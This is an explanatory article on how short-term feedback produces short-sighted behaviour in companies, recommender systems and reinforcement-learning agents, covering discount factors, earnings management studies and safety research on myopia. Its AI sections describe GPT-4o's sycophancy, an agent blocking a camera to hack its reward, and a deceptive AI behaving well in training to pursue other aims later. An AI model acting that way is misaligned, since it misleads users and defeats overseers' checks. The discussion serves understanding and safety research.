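# Short-term feedback and short-sighted behaviour in companies, recommender systems and trained AI agents

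## Three meanings of a short horizon

Short-term feedback is any measurement of a system's performance that arrives soon after the system acts. Investors judge companies on quarterly earnings. Online platforms tune recommender systems, the software that picks which posts or videos a user sees next, to raise clicks. Developers train many chat models on people's ratings of single replies. Each of these numbers is a proxy, meaning it stands in for something people want that comes later, such as a company that is still sound in ten years, a feed its users don't regret, or advice that holds up. A system judged on a proxy may neglect the future, but whether it reliably does so is hard to settle, partly because "short-sighted" can mean several things.

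The oldest version of the worry is about companies. Stock analysts publish forecasts of a firm's earnings, and missing a forecast even slightly can sharply lower the firm's share price. eBay's fell 22 percent when the company missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by a penny, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Using US workplace safety records, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* that firms that met or just beat their forecast had significantly higher injury and illness rates than firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* puts the difference at 5 to 15 percent in the periods of greatest pressure. The injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary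 spending. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?* lists training and preventative maintenance among the things firms cut. The study is observational, so some other problem could have caused both the narrow beat and the injuries, though the study controls for several candidates.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes early recommender algorithms as optimizing aggressively for clicks, views or likes. Researchers and platforms later recognized that these signals often diverge from users' longer-term interests. Many turned to retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, but this measure is also flawed because addicted users keep coming back too.

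On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o chat model that made it endorse harmful and delusional statements, and withdrew the update four days later, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts. OpenAI had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help shape its models. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

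### Reward now and reward later

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has exact terms for these situations. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates them with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step the robot (the agent) observes its battery level (the state) and either searches for cans, waits for someone to bring one, or recharges (the action). It then receives a single number as a reward, which is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one game of chess, and the return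 doesn't include any rewards after the episode ends.

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. It usually applies a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step it lies in the future. If r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on, the ordinary objective is to maximize the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

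while the myopic objective is to maximize the expected value of

r₁

and nothing else. Setting γ to 0 makes the two objectives identical. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps beyond the next one still counts for about 35 percent of its size. With γ at 0.5 it counts for a tenth of one percent.

The soda-can robot shows how the myopic objective can reduce total reward. Recharging brings no immediate reward, while waiting occasionally brings a can, so a robot that maximizes only r₁ never recharges. But myopia does no harm in tasks where each action affects only the reward that immediately follows it, because taking the best next reward every time also gives the best total.

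Systems are trained on short horizons mostly because long ones are hard to learn from. If a reward arrives after a thousand actions, the training method has to work out which of them deserve credit, which is called the credit assignment problem. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, trained language models on extremely hard mathematics problems. The models made no progress when rewarded only for the final outcome, but improved when rewarded for partial progress. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for their users' well-being, traces a drift in chat models to the same difficulty. Effects on well-being are delayed and noisy, so training comes to rely on more plentiful signals, such as engagement (clicks, replies, time spent).

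Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) found in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* that people give too much weight to early information about rewards, even when getting it early brings no benefit. A person can therefore look impatient without valuing the future any less.

### Skipping maintenance

Suppose that skipping the maintenance of a machine saves 3 in the current period and costs 1 in each of the next five. The saving is 3, the cost is 5, and the owner ends up 2 worse off than if the machine had had its service. An agent with a discount factor of 0 compares a gain of 3 with a gain of nothing, and skips. For any other discount factor, skipping is worth

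3 − (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)

At γ = 0.5 the bracket comes to 0.97, so the agent still skips maintenance. At γ = 0.9 it comes to 3.69, so the agent does the maintenance. The choice changes at about γ = 0.83.

An agent with γ = 0.8 gives the cost in the fifth period about a third of its full weight, yet it makes the same mistake as the agent that counts only the present. The threshold also depends on when the loss occurs. If the whole cost of 5 fell in the fifth period, the agent would need a discount factor above 0.90 to choose maintenance.

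Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) found the same kind of flip in trained models. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, they built a task in which a model has to identify a hidden target. Before answering, it can consult noisy tools, each with a cost, within a limited budget. The task is small enough to compute the best possible plan exactly, so the researchers could compare the models' choices with those of the full planner and of a one-step rule that values a tool only by how much it improves the answer right away. Models trained on the final outcome chose most like the planner. Models trained with γ = 0 on a score for immediate progress chose most like the one-step rule, and so did a small pretrained language model that received the task in ordinary English.

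The researchers then kept a progress score fixed and raised γ. Agreement with the planner overtook agreement with the one-step rule at a γ between 0.5 and 0.7. The tasks are small and tightly structured, and a model can agree with a reference rule without computing that rule internally. Still, the test is about as direct as possible, and short-term training did produce short-sighted choices in it.

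Changing the reward can make the agent maintain the machine even with a discount factor of 0. If someone who can foresee the damage subtracts it from the agent's score at the moment of skipping, the immediate reward for skipping becomes 3 − 5 = −2. The reward for maintaining is still 0, so an agent that counts only its next reward maintains the machine. Such a reward is a forward-looking signal, meaning that it arrives immediately but contains a forecast of later results. A company's share price is also such a signal to the extent that investors look ahead. To work, the forecast must include more than 3 of the 5 units of damage. A forecaster who sees only two periods ahead would set the reward for skipping at 3 − 2 = 1, and the agent would skip maintenance again.

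### Feedback, optimization and behaviour

The agent that skips maintenance and the agent that performs it have the same discount factor, so both are "myopic" in one sense, but only one is in another. Three quantities therefore need separate names. The *feedback horizon* is how long after an action its consequences still count in the measured reward. The *optimization horizon* is how many later rewards count when training strengthens or weakens an action, and the discount factor usually sets it. The *behavioural horizon* is how far ahead the trained system's computation, plans or goals reach. These three need not move together, although people often assume they do.

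A model can get frequent, immediate feedback and still be trained to optimize for results far in the future. In the tool-choosing experiment, each score measured only the progress a model had just made, but with γ close to 1, training also credited an action with the progress that came after it, and the models behaved like planners. Wu and colleagues also designed step-by-step scores whose sum ranks actions in the same order as the final outcome does, and models trained on those scores stayed close to the planner too.

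The opposite combination occurs when training counts one reward per action but whoever assigns the reward waits to see how the action turned out. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that optimize only their next reward. Part of that reward is non-myopic approval, an overseer's immediate judgement of how useful the action will be later. When the approval depended on observed outcomes instead, the agents could again learn undesirable strategies that took several steps to produce a benefit. The optimization horizon was still one step, but the reward now reflected what happened after the action.

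Behaviour can also be more far-sighted than the training objective suggests. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step, so it increases total discounted reward when the discount factor γ is above one half. Agents trained with γ = 0 defected. The researchers then added an outer loop of selection, which periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often came to cooperate, although each one's own training still counted only the present reward. This is partly because the outer loop lengthened the real optimization horizon, but cooperation also appeared when selection took place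 after every step.

Language models are a less contrived example. At each position in a text, training scores only the model's prediction of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained a model on an artificial task that it could do well only by computing certain values before it needed them, and it learned to do so. On ordinary text, they found little such preparation in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones. Even the larger models are tiny by current standards, so the increase with size is more informative than the amounts they found.

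### Harm and safeguard

In companies and recommender systems, short-sightedness is the harm. Denton and colleagues extend this complaint to chat models, arguing that replies that please a user today may weaken the user's skills or relationships over months of use, and that ratings of single replies don't measure this loss.

Some AI safety researchers want agents to be short-sighted. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay from 2021, describes an agent with a button that gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. As in the maintenance problem, the choice is between a gain now and a larger loss later, but here the goal is an agent that reliably presses the button. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more reward later. A deceptive AI system would make the same trade if it behaved well throughout training in order to pursue some other aim after release.

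The same reasoning applies to reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer would not want. In one of the test environments that Farquhar and colleagues built, an agent can block a camera on which its reward depends and then score twice. Blocking the camera is worthwhile only because of the reward that comes afterwards, so an agent indifferent to later reward has no reason to learn to block it, even if nobody watching would recognize this as cheating. This indifference does not protect against an exploit that earns its reward in a single step, such as flattery in a single chat reply. Nor does it guarantee that an agent won't scheme for some reason other than its reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, describes a similar hope that an AI that cares only about the return on its current action might be less likely to seize power than one that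 cares about the whole episode, while behaving the same in typical cases and so being just as useful.

A short horizon can lead a recommender to neglect its users' later interests, but it can also remove an incentive to reshape those users. Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It could raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its audience until the people left are easy to predict. Changing the audience raises the score only later, so a learner that counts only immediate reward has no incentive to do it.

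All of this depends on whether a short optimization horizon produces a short behavioural horizon. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and warns that the training might produce the cognition but doesn't ensure it. If short-term training does reliably produce myopia, a platform that trains on clicks should expect its system to neglect whatever clicks don't capture, and a safety team that sets the discount factor to 0 gets the protection it wanted. If it doesn't, the platform may have less to fear than its critics suppose, but the safety team is relying on a safeguard that could fail unnoticed.

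## Why managers give up later value to meet an earnings target

A manager who wants a high share price should look after the company's future if that price is a forward-looking signal, like the one that led a short-sighted agent to maintain its machine. The economist Michael Jensen argued along these lines in 1986. He said managers become short-sighted when they own little stock and their pay depends on accounting earnings, or when they misunderstand what moves the share price.

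*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a model in which a manager who cares about the share price gives up good investments to raise current earnings, even though every investor is rational. The more the manager cares about the current price, the worse the problem becomes.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

In the model, a company's natural earnings are what it would earn each year if the manager did nothing to shift profit between years. When natural earnings change, part of the change lasts and part is luck that disappears the following year. Neither the manager nor the investors can see the two parts separately.

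The manager can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's. No bank is involved. The manager might sell an asset too early, or skip an investment that would have paid off. Borrowing an amount b adds b to this year's earnings and takes c(b) from next year's, so that

reported earnings = natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

The first dollar of earnings that a manager brings forward to this year costs the company 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return shareholders require. Each further dollar costs more than the one before, because the manager sacrifices the least valuable projects first. The company's long-run value is therefore highest when b, the amount brought forward, is zero.

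The model depends on investors seeing reported earnings but not the borrowing from later earnings. Investors can easily see a new factory. But if a company assigns fewer staff to its clients, its accounts show only the lower operating costs, not the loyalty it will lose later. Charging too much can have the same effect if it raises this year's profit but loses market share.

To estimate natural earnings, investors subtract the borrowing they expect and add back the repayment they expect. They then forecast future earnings from a weighted average of these estimates. The weight on the latest year, α, depends on k, the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the luck:

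α = √(k + k²/4) − k/2

If earnings are mostly luck, α is close to 0 and one good year hardly changes the forecast. An extra dollar of apparent natural earnings raises the forecast for every future year by α dollars, and that stream is worth α/r today. If k is one half, α is also one half, and with r at 10 percent the extra dollar adds five dollars to the company's market value.

The manager owns shares. The company pays out its earnings as a dividend, after which the manager sells a fraction π of the shares at the market price and keeps the rest. Stein also lets π stand for other reasons to care about today's price, such as the chance of a takeover or the need to issue new stock. The manager chooses b to maximize

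this year's earnings + π × share price + (1 − π) × next year's earnings/(1 + r)

One more borrowed dollar brings in 1 through the dividend and πα/r through the price. It costs (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r), where c′(b) is what the last borrowed dollar takes from next year's earnings. The manager stops borrowing when gain and cost are equal, which gives the equilibrium condition

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

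If π is 0, the right-hand side is 1 + r and the manager borrows nothing. Any higher π leads to some borrowing. If r is 10 percent, α is again ½, and the manager sells only 3 percent of the shares each year, the right-hand side is about 1.30. The manager then borrows until the last dollar costs $1.30 next year, and so turns down hidden investments that return less than 30 percent. Shareholders would want every one that returns more than 10 percent.

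### A market that nobody fools

Suppose this leads every company to borrow 5, and investors know it. Apart from the repayment of last year's borrowing, which investors add back, a company with natural earnings of 100 reports 105, and investors correctly read this as 100. If its manager borrows nothing and honestly reports 100, investors can't tell that nothing was borrowed and read the figure as 95. If each dollar of earnings adds five dollars of market value, honest reporting lowers that value by 25.

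The problem would remain even if investors took reported earnings at face value, because a manager with natural earnings of 100 could then gain by borrowing 5 from next year's earnings and reporting 105. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't mark them down, but this can't last. If borrowing 5 reduces the next year's earnings by 6, a company that borrows 5 every year ends up reporting 99.

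The maintenance example had a different outcome because the forecaster knew whether the agent had serviced its machine. Stein's investors know how much managers usually skip, but not how much this manager has skipped. They make the same deduction whatever the manager does, so it doesn't discourage managers from skipping. The manager doesn't undervalue the future in the ordinary sense, because the manager uses the same discount rate as the shareholders.

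Jensen points out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, and takes this as evidence that managers have no reason to underinvest. Stein replies that underinvestment would produce the same rise. If managers accept only projects that return more than 30 percent, an announced project must be very good, and investors should welcome it.

Stein's model may overstate the problem because its manager ignores next year's share price, which falls when repayment lowers that year's reported earnings. A manager who expected to sell shares again next year would borrow less. Stein acknowledges the inconsistency, suggests avoiding it by assuming a new generation of managers each year, and maintains that the main results don't depend on it. The model fits best where a manager has a particular reason to care about today's price, such as a takeover bid or a coming share issue.

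Stein also warns that company accounts are a poor place to look for this behaviour, because managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that accounts record most clearly. Researchers can instead ask managers about it.

### A good project at a bad time

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs). They collected the answers mainly in late 2003, by e-mail and at a conference in New York. The overall response rate was about 10 percent. Most of their figures cover the 312 companies they could identify as publicly traded. They also interviewed 20 executives for 40 to 90 minutes each, on condition of anonymity.

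One question described an investment opportunity that arises near the end of a quarter. The company's cost of capital, meaning the return its investors require, is 12 percent. The project returns 16 percent at the same risk, so it would make the company more valuable. But it would also lower that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. The analysts' consensus forecast is $1.90 a share. Executives gave the probability that their company would take the project in each of four situations.

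| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average probability of taking it | Executives answering 100% | Executives answering 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% | 4% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% | 10% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% | 14% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% | 20% |

The project is equally good in every row. When taking it would mean missing the forecast, the average probability drops by 21 points and far fewer executives are certain their company would go ahead. The 59 percent is an average of stated probabilities, not the share of managers who would take the project, although Graham and colleagues sometimes describe it that way.

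Managers might refuse even if their company would still meet the forecast, because they want to beat it or keep a cushion against bad news before the quarter ends, or because they require a return above 16 percent. Requiring such a high return would fit Stein's model, but the requirement would apply in all four situations, so it can't explain the drop from 80 to 59.

Executives were also asked what their company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of the quarter. Of those surveyed, 79.9 percent agreed that it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3 percent agreed that it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 7.9 percent agreed that it might change accounting assumptions, for example about pensions. Agreeing to the delay is an admission of a small harm, because that option mentioned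 a sacrifice in value. Agreeing to the spending cuts isn't necessarily an admission of harm, since that option didn't mention any loss and some advertising isn't worth its cost.

The most quoted figure, that 78 percent of executives would give up value, is about smoothing earnings rather than meeting a target. When asked how large a sacrifice in value their company would make to avoid bumpy earnings, 52 percent chose a small one, 24 percent a moderate one and 2 percent a large one. Asking "how large" may have encouraged people to admit to some sacrifice. Smoothing can also mean holding profit back in a good quarter. One company with an unexpected gain of $400 million paid for financial contracts that spread it over ten quarters, with $40 million in each quarter.

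These results are easy to confuse. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004), the working-paper version of the study, states that 55 percent of managers would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing the consensus. This statement seems to combine the 55.3 percent who might delay a project at a small sacrifice with the separate question about the 16 percent return.

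### Credibility, careers and bonuses

When Graham and colleagues asked why companies try to meet earnings benchmarks, 86.3 percent of executives agreed that it builds credibility with investors and 82.2 percent that it maintains or raises the share price. The management team's outside reputation came next, at 77.4 percent. Only 40.1 percent agreed that bonuses were a reason, and 30.3 percent disagreed.

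The interviews help explain why bonuses ranked low. Companies often set internal targets above the analysts' forecast, so meeting the forecast doesn't secure the bonus. Missing it can still damage a career, because other employers may conclude that the executive is incompetent or can't forecast. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one executive said. Executives may also be more willing to admit worrying about the share price than about their own pay.

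A manager who gives up the company's later value to protect their own career may be thinking many years ahead. If employers and investors judge managers on quarterly earnings, that short measurement period gives even a patient manager a reason to protect this quarter's figure.

The interviews also suggest why a tiny miss can have large consequences, as it did for eBay. Several CFOs assumed that every company manages its earnings, and they commonly thought a sound company can always find another cent or two. Investors may therefore take a miss as a sign that the company has used up its reserves and is hiding something worse. One CFO compared it to seeing a cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. Stein's honest company has a similar problem, because investors discount its earnings for padding it never added.

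Most executives who accepted giving up later value to meet an earnings target thought the market's reaction to a miss would do more harm. Of the 20 interviewed, 15 said that every company would or should make this trade, as long as it stayed within accounting rules and the sacrifice wasn't too large.

### Already below the forecast

The last row of the project table suggests that managers don't give up value only to avoid missing a target. In that row, the company is 50 cents below the forecast and will miss it with or without the project. If avoiding a miss were the only motive, the probability of taking the project should climb back towards 80 percent, but it falls to 52 percent, which surprised Graham and colleagues. Only 12 percent of executives were more willing to take the project in this situation than in the one before it.

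Stein's model has no earnings target. Every dollar of earnings moves the share price by the same amount, so a manager who is far below the forecast still has a reason to avoid losing another 10 cents. That could explain why willingness to take the project doesn't recover. But the model also predicts equal willingness in all four rows, whereas 21 points of the 28-point decline occur where the project causes a miss. The answers suggest that every cent matters to managers, but that the cents that decide between a hit and a miss matter most. If so, abolishing analysts' forecasts would remove only part of the pressure to give up later value.

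There are other possible explanations. Of the executives, 85.1 percent considered earnings in the same quarter of the previous year an important benchmark, and 73.5 percent considered the consensus forecast important, so a company that has missed one benchmark may still be trying to meet another. The executives also weren't told the reason for the shortfall, so some may have imagined a company in trouble that ought to save its cash.

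### How far to trust the answers

All of these results are executives' answers about what their company would do. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs may not match actions and that executives may be repeating what they learned in business school. They also suggest that the results could understate how common the practice is, because people don't readily admit to destroying value. That is possible, but executives who can blame the market for their decisions have less reason to hide them.

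The answers from private companies are a reason for caution. The survey included up to 46 of these companies, whose shares don't trade on a stock market. Yet their average probabilities for the four situations were 79, 63, 53 and 46 percent, which did not differ statistically significantly from those of public companies. Perhaps private companies face similar pressure from banks, or are preparing to sell shares. But some executives may have been describing how they think companies in general behave.

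The differences between industries don't fit Stein's account neatly either. He expects less pressure on start-ups, because their current earnings are little help in predicting their future. In the survey, technology companies were less willing than others (51 percent against 61) to take the project when it would make them just miss the forecast. Many technology companies are mature, so this isn't a direct test of his prediction, but it doesn't support it.

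The fall from 80 to 59 is more trustworthy than either number alone. The same executives considered the same project in both situations, so a general tendency to sound bold or cautious would affect both answers. But they saw the four situations together, which may have prompted them to give different answers.

*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), an expanded account with further interviews, describes a real decision at a prominent company. The company had four very valuable long-term projects and enough capital for all of them, but it took only two because the CFO worried about missing the next few quarters' targets. The paper also claims that companies destroy more value by chasing earnings targets than investors lost in the famous fraud cases. The survey can't establish this, since it didn't measure amounts, and most respondents who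 were willing to give up value for smooth earnings chose a small sacrifice.

The survey's timing may have exaggerated the gap between the 79.9 percent who might cut spending and the 7.9 percent who might change accounting assumptions. The energy company Enron had collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required top executives to certify their companies' accounts, so accounting tricks had become dangerous to use and embarrassing to admit. One CFO pointed out that auditors can question an accounting choice but can't readily challenge an ordinary business decision. The timing probably didn't create the preference for cutting spending, since Graham and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which managers already considered it more ethical to manage earnings through operating decisions than through accounting.

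### Later surveys

For *Earnings Quality* (2012), Dichev, Graham and colleagues surveyed CFOs in late 2011, including 169 at public companies. The CFOs estimated that in any given period about 20 percent of companies use legal accounting choices to misrepresent their performance, typically by about 10 percent of earnings per share. The reasons they gave were again the share price, pressure to hit benchmarks and fear for careers, but also pay. The mention of pay casts some doubt on the low ranking of bonuses in 2003, though pay includes more than bonuses. The survey covered accounting choices, so it can't confirm how often companies give up good projects.

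The consulting firm McKinsey came closer to repeating the end-of-quarter question in a survey of executives and directors around the world in late 2015 and early 2016. *Rising to the challenge of short-termism*, by Barton, Bailey and Zoffer, presents the results. It was published for FCLT Global, an organization that campaigns for longer-term business decisions. Of the 252 respondents who said long-term thinking wasn't a major part of their management team's culture, 71 percent thought their company would cut discretionary spending and 55 percent thought it would delay a project at some loss of value. Among the 132 who said it was, the figures were 45 and 33 percent.

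In the two groups combined, about 62 percent would cut spending and 47 percent would delay a project, compared with 79.9 and 55.3 percent in 2003. The willingness to make such cuts was therefore not limited to the years after Enron. The lower figures don't show that companies have become more patient, because the 2003 figures came from a US survey of financial executives at public companies.

The McKinsey survey also included a scenario in which a company can meet its annual profit target only by slowing promising investments in Asia. Half of the respondents said their company would keep investing and explain the shortfall. A third said it would scale back radically in the markets with the least potential, and 11 percent said it would cut spending across the board.

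More recent evidence is more limited. *How Executives Can Help Sustain Value Creation for the Long Term* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) reports another survey by FCLT Global and McKinsey, in which executives still felt pressure to meet near-term earnings targets at the expense of long-term strategy. Managers believed their chief executives would move money and staff away from strategic projects to meet short-term goals. In 2024 McKinsey found finance chiefs looking beyond short-term concerns more than in previous years, according to Fortune (2024), but that finding covers what they focus on, not what they would do to avoid missing an earnings target.

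In the 2015–16 McKinsey survey, 61 percent of respondents from companies with a long-term culture expected no change in their company's behaviour if it was likely to miss a target, against 33 percent of other respondents. Columbia Business School's *CEOs and CFOs Share How Corporate Culture Matters* describes a survey of nearly 2,000 executives that also linked effective cultures with less short-termism. Culture may help managers resist the pressure. But the McKinsey respondents described both their company's culture and its likely behaviour, and someone who considers a company long-term is likely to expect it to act that way. Records of companies' actual spending avoid this problem, though they don't show the hidden investments that Stein thought most at risk.

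## Company data on pay, reporting and investment

A company that cuts its research budget may be protecting this quarter's earnings, or it may have run out of good ideas, and its accounts look much the same either way. To separate the two explanations, researchers can use features of pay contracts that make a manager care more about today's share price but are unrelated to the quality of the company's projects.

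### When a chief executive's shares vest

Chief executives receive much of their pay in shares and in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. They can't sell the shares or use the options until these vest, and most grants take three to five years to vest fully. An executive with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to sell some shares once they vest, so the share price matters more to them in a quarter when a large block vests. In Stein's model, a large vesting block raises π, the fraction of shares the manager is about to sell, so the manager should borrow more from later earnings.

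Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, treated vesting dates as a natural experiment, in which events divide cases roughly as a researcher's experiment would. A board sets the vesting timetable when it grants the shares. When a large block vests therefore depends mostly on decisions made several years earlier, and hardly at all on whether the company has good projects at the time. The chief executive knows the date in advance and has time to act on it.

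Two more obvious measures of short-term pressure, an executive's total shareholding and actual share sales, would be misleading. Total shareholding doesn't show that pressure, because an executive who plans to keep the shares for ten years has a reason to protect the company's future. Share sales do show it, but executives choose when to sell, and one who privately knows that business is getting worse may sell shares and cut investment for that reason alone.

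The data covered US companies from 2006 to 2011. The researchers compared quarters with more and less vesting at the same company, controlling for the company's investment opportunities and its ability to pay for them, and for the executive's other pay, age and tenure. They measured investment as research and development plus net capital expenditure, such as spending on buildings and equipment. When the value of vesting shares and options rose by one standard deviation, growth in investment fell by 0.2 percent of the company's total assets at an annual rate. This fall is about $2 million a year for a company with assets of $1 billion, and equals 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets.

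In the same quarters, companies were also more likely to issue optimistic guidance about their coming earnings, and chief executives' share sales clustered just after that guidance. Announced earnings were more likely to beat the analysts' forecast by a narrow margin, but no more likely to beat it by a wide one. This is consistent with executives raising expectations to sell their shares at a good price, and cutting investment enough to meet those expectations.

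If boards had timed the vesting to coincide with a lull in good projects, that could explain the result, but they would have had to predict the lull to within a quarter, years ahead. The result held when the researchers used only grants at least two years old, and also when they left out shares that vest only if the company performs well.

A harder objection is that the cuts may have been good for the company. If chief executives tend to spend too much, worrying about the share price could restrain them. Edmans and colleagues reasoned that an executive trying to make the company more efficient would improve other things too, but they found no change in sales growth or in operating costs relative to sales. The link was also generally weaker where short-sightedness would harm the executive more or benefit them less. Examples are companies with several large shareholders, who have reason to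 look beyond current earnings, and companies with younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect. Both tests are indirect, because an executive could cancel wasteful projects without changing anything else.

The sums involved are also puzzlingly small. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting was associated with only about $140,000 more in share sales by the chief executive in the same quarter. If the cuts raised the share price by 5 percent, the executive would gain about $7,000 on those extra sales, which seems too little to motivate cutting a company's investment. A few executives may sell far more than the average, and some may sell in later quarters. Even so, the direction of the effect is easier to believe than the idea that each executive carefully calculates the profit.

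### Value lost or value moved

Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, studied buybacks and acquisitions, whose results are easier to judge than those of a cancelled project. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, and it has paid too much if they later do badly. An acquisition is often large enough to account for a good part of a company's later share returns.

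From 2006 to 2015, companies bought back shares in 37.5 percent of quarters and announced an acquisition in 15.8 percent. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting raised the probability of a buyback by 1.2 percentage points and of an acquisition by 0.6 points. The table gives the difference in share returns associated with the same rise in vesting, both around the decision and in the years that followed.

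| Period | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Two quarters around the event, annual rate | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| First year afterwards | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Second year | −0.75% | −0.37% (not statistically significant) |
| Third year | no loss reported | −0.73% |
| Fourth year | no loss reported | −0.62% |

The later losses are several times larger than the early gains, whereas the two would roughly cancel if the executives had only brought a gain forward. The first row gives an annualised rate for a half-year period, so the actual early gains are about 0.3 percent for buybacks and 0.7 percent for acquisitions. The later losses add up to about 1.9 percent for buybacks and 2.5 percent for acquisitions.

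For example, the software company Bazaarvoice bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012, and its share price rose above $20. Its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice began an antitrust case, which eventually forced the company to sell PowerReviews, and the share price fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the purchase would leave them with no competitors, so they probably knew a lawsuit was likely.

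Chief executives also tended to sell their own shares shortly after announcing a buyback. Companies usually justify buybacks by arguing that their shares are cheap, and it's hard to see why a chief executive who believed that would sell.

The losses fell on shareholders who kept their shares, but much of the money may have gone to other people. A company that overpays for its own shares enriches the people who sell them, including the chief executive, just as overpaying for a competitor enriches the competitor's owners. Edmans and colleagues found that vesting predicted later write-downs of acquisitions, which points to overpayment. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that short-term incentives hurt long-term shareholders, but weaker evidence that they reduce economic output. It also isn't evidence against buybacks in general, since earlier studies found positive long-run returns after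 the average buyback.

### Reporting more often

Pay determines how much an executive cares about the next few months' share price. Reporting rules determine how often investors get the earnings figures they base that price on. To see why frequency might matter, suppose a company spends 10 on staff training in February, and the training brings in 12 in May. Quarterly reports would show a loss of 10 and then a gain of 12, while a half-yearly report would show a gain of 2. A manager who fears reporting a loss would skip the training under quarterly reporting but go ahead under half-yearly reporting.

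If the 12 arrives five years later, the first report shows a loss of 10 whether reports are quarterly or half-yearly. Moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports lengthens the feedback horizon by three months, which helps only projects whose returns arrive within those extra months. Any larger effect would have to come from less attention overall to short-term results.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, required companies to report annually from 1935, half-yearly from 1955 and quarterly from 1970, according to its proposal *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Many companies began reporting more often before the rules required it. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compared changes in investment at companies that began reporting more often between 1950 and 1970 with changes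 at similar companies that kept their existing schedule. Investment fell by about 1.5 to 1.9 percent of total assets at the companies that began reporting more often.

This effect is very large. For a company with $1 billion of assets, it means a fall of $15 million to $19 million a year, seven to ten times the fall that Edmans, Fang and Lewellen associate with a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting. Their figure concerns ordinary variation in an executive's pay, while this one concerns a lasting change in how a company reports. But the size of the effect is a reason to ask whether something else changed too. Companies that moved early chose when to do so, and a company may start reporting more often just as its business matures and its need to invest declines.

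More frequent reports could also reduce investment by discouraging managers from starting bad projects. In a theoretical model by Gigler and colleagues (2014), which the SEC cites, frequent reports can make managers short-sighted, but they also let investors punish bad projects sooner. Either effect could explain a fall in investment. Kraft and colleagues considered both and judged short-sightedness the better explanation of their results.

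Britain began requiring quarterly reports in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) studied both changes in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*. They found no statistically significant effect on investment when the requirement began. When it ended, the companies that stopped quarterly reporting invested no differently from those that continued.

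### Why the two countries differ

The rules differed in what companies had to report. The quarterly statement that Britain required could be a short description of events with no profit figure. Managers can't inflate a profit figure that their company doesn't publish, so the British rule created much less of the pressure that Stein describes.

The end of the requirement was also a weak test because investors still wanted quarterly reports, so fewer than 10 percent of companies stopped issuing them, according to the consulting firm Stout. Those companies chose to stop, and a company whose investors never worried much about quarterly figures has the least to lose by stopping. With so few companies changing, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one from vesting.

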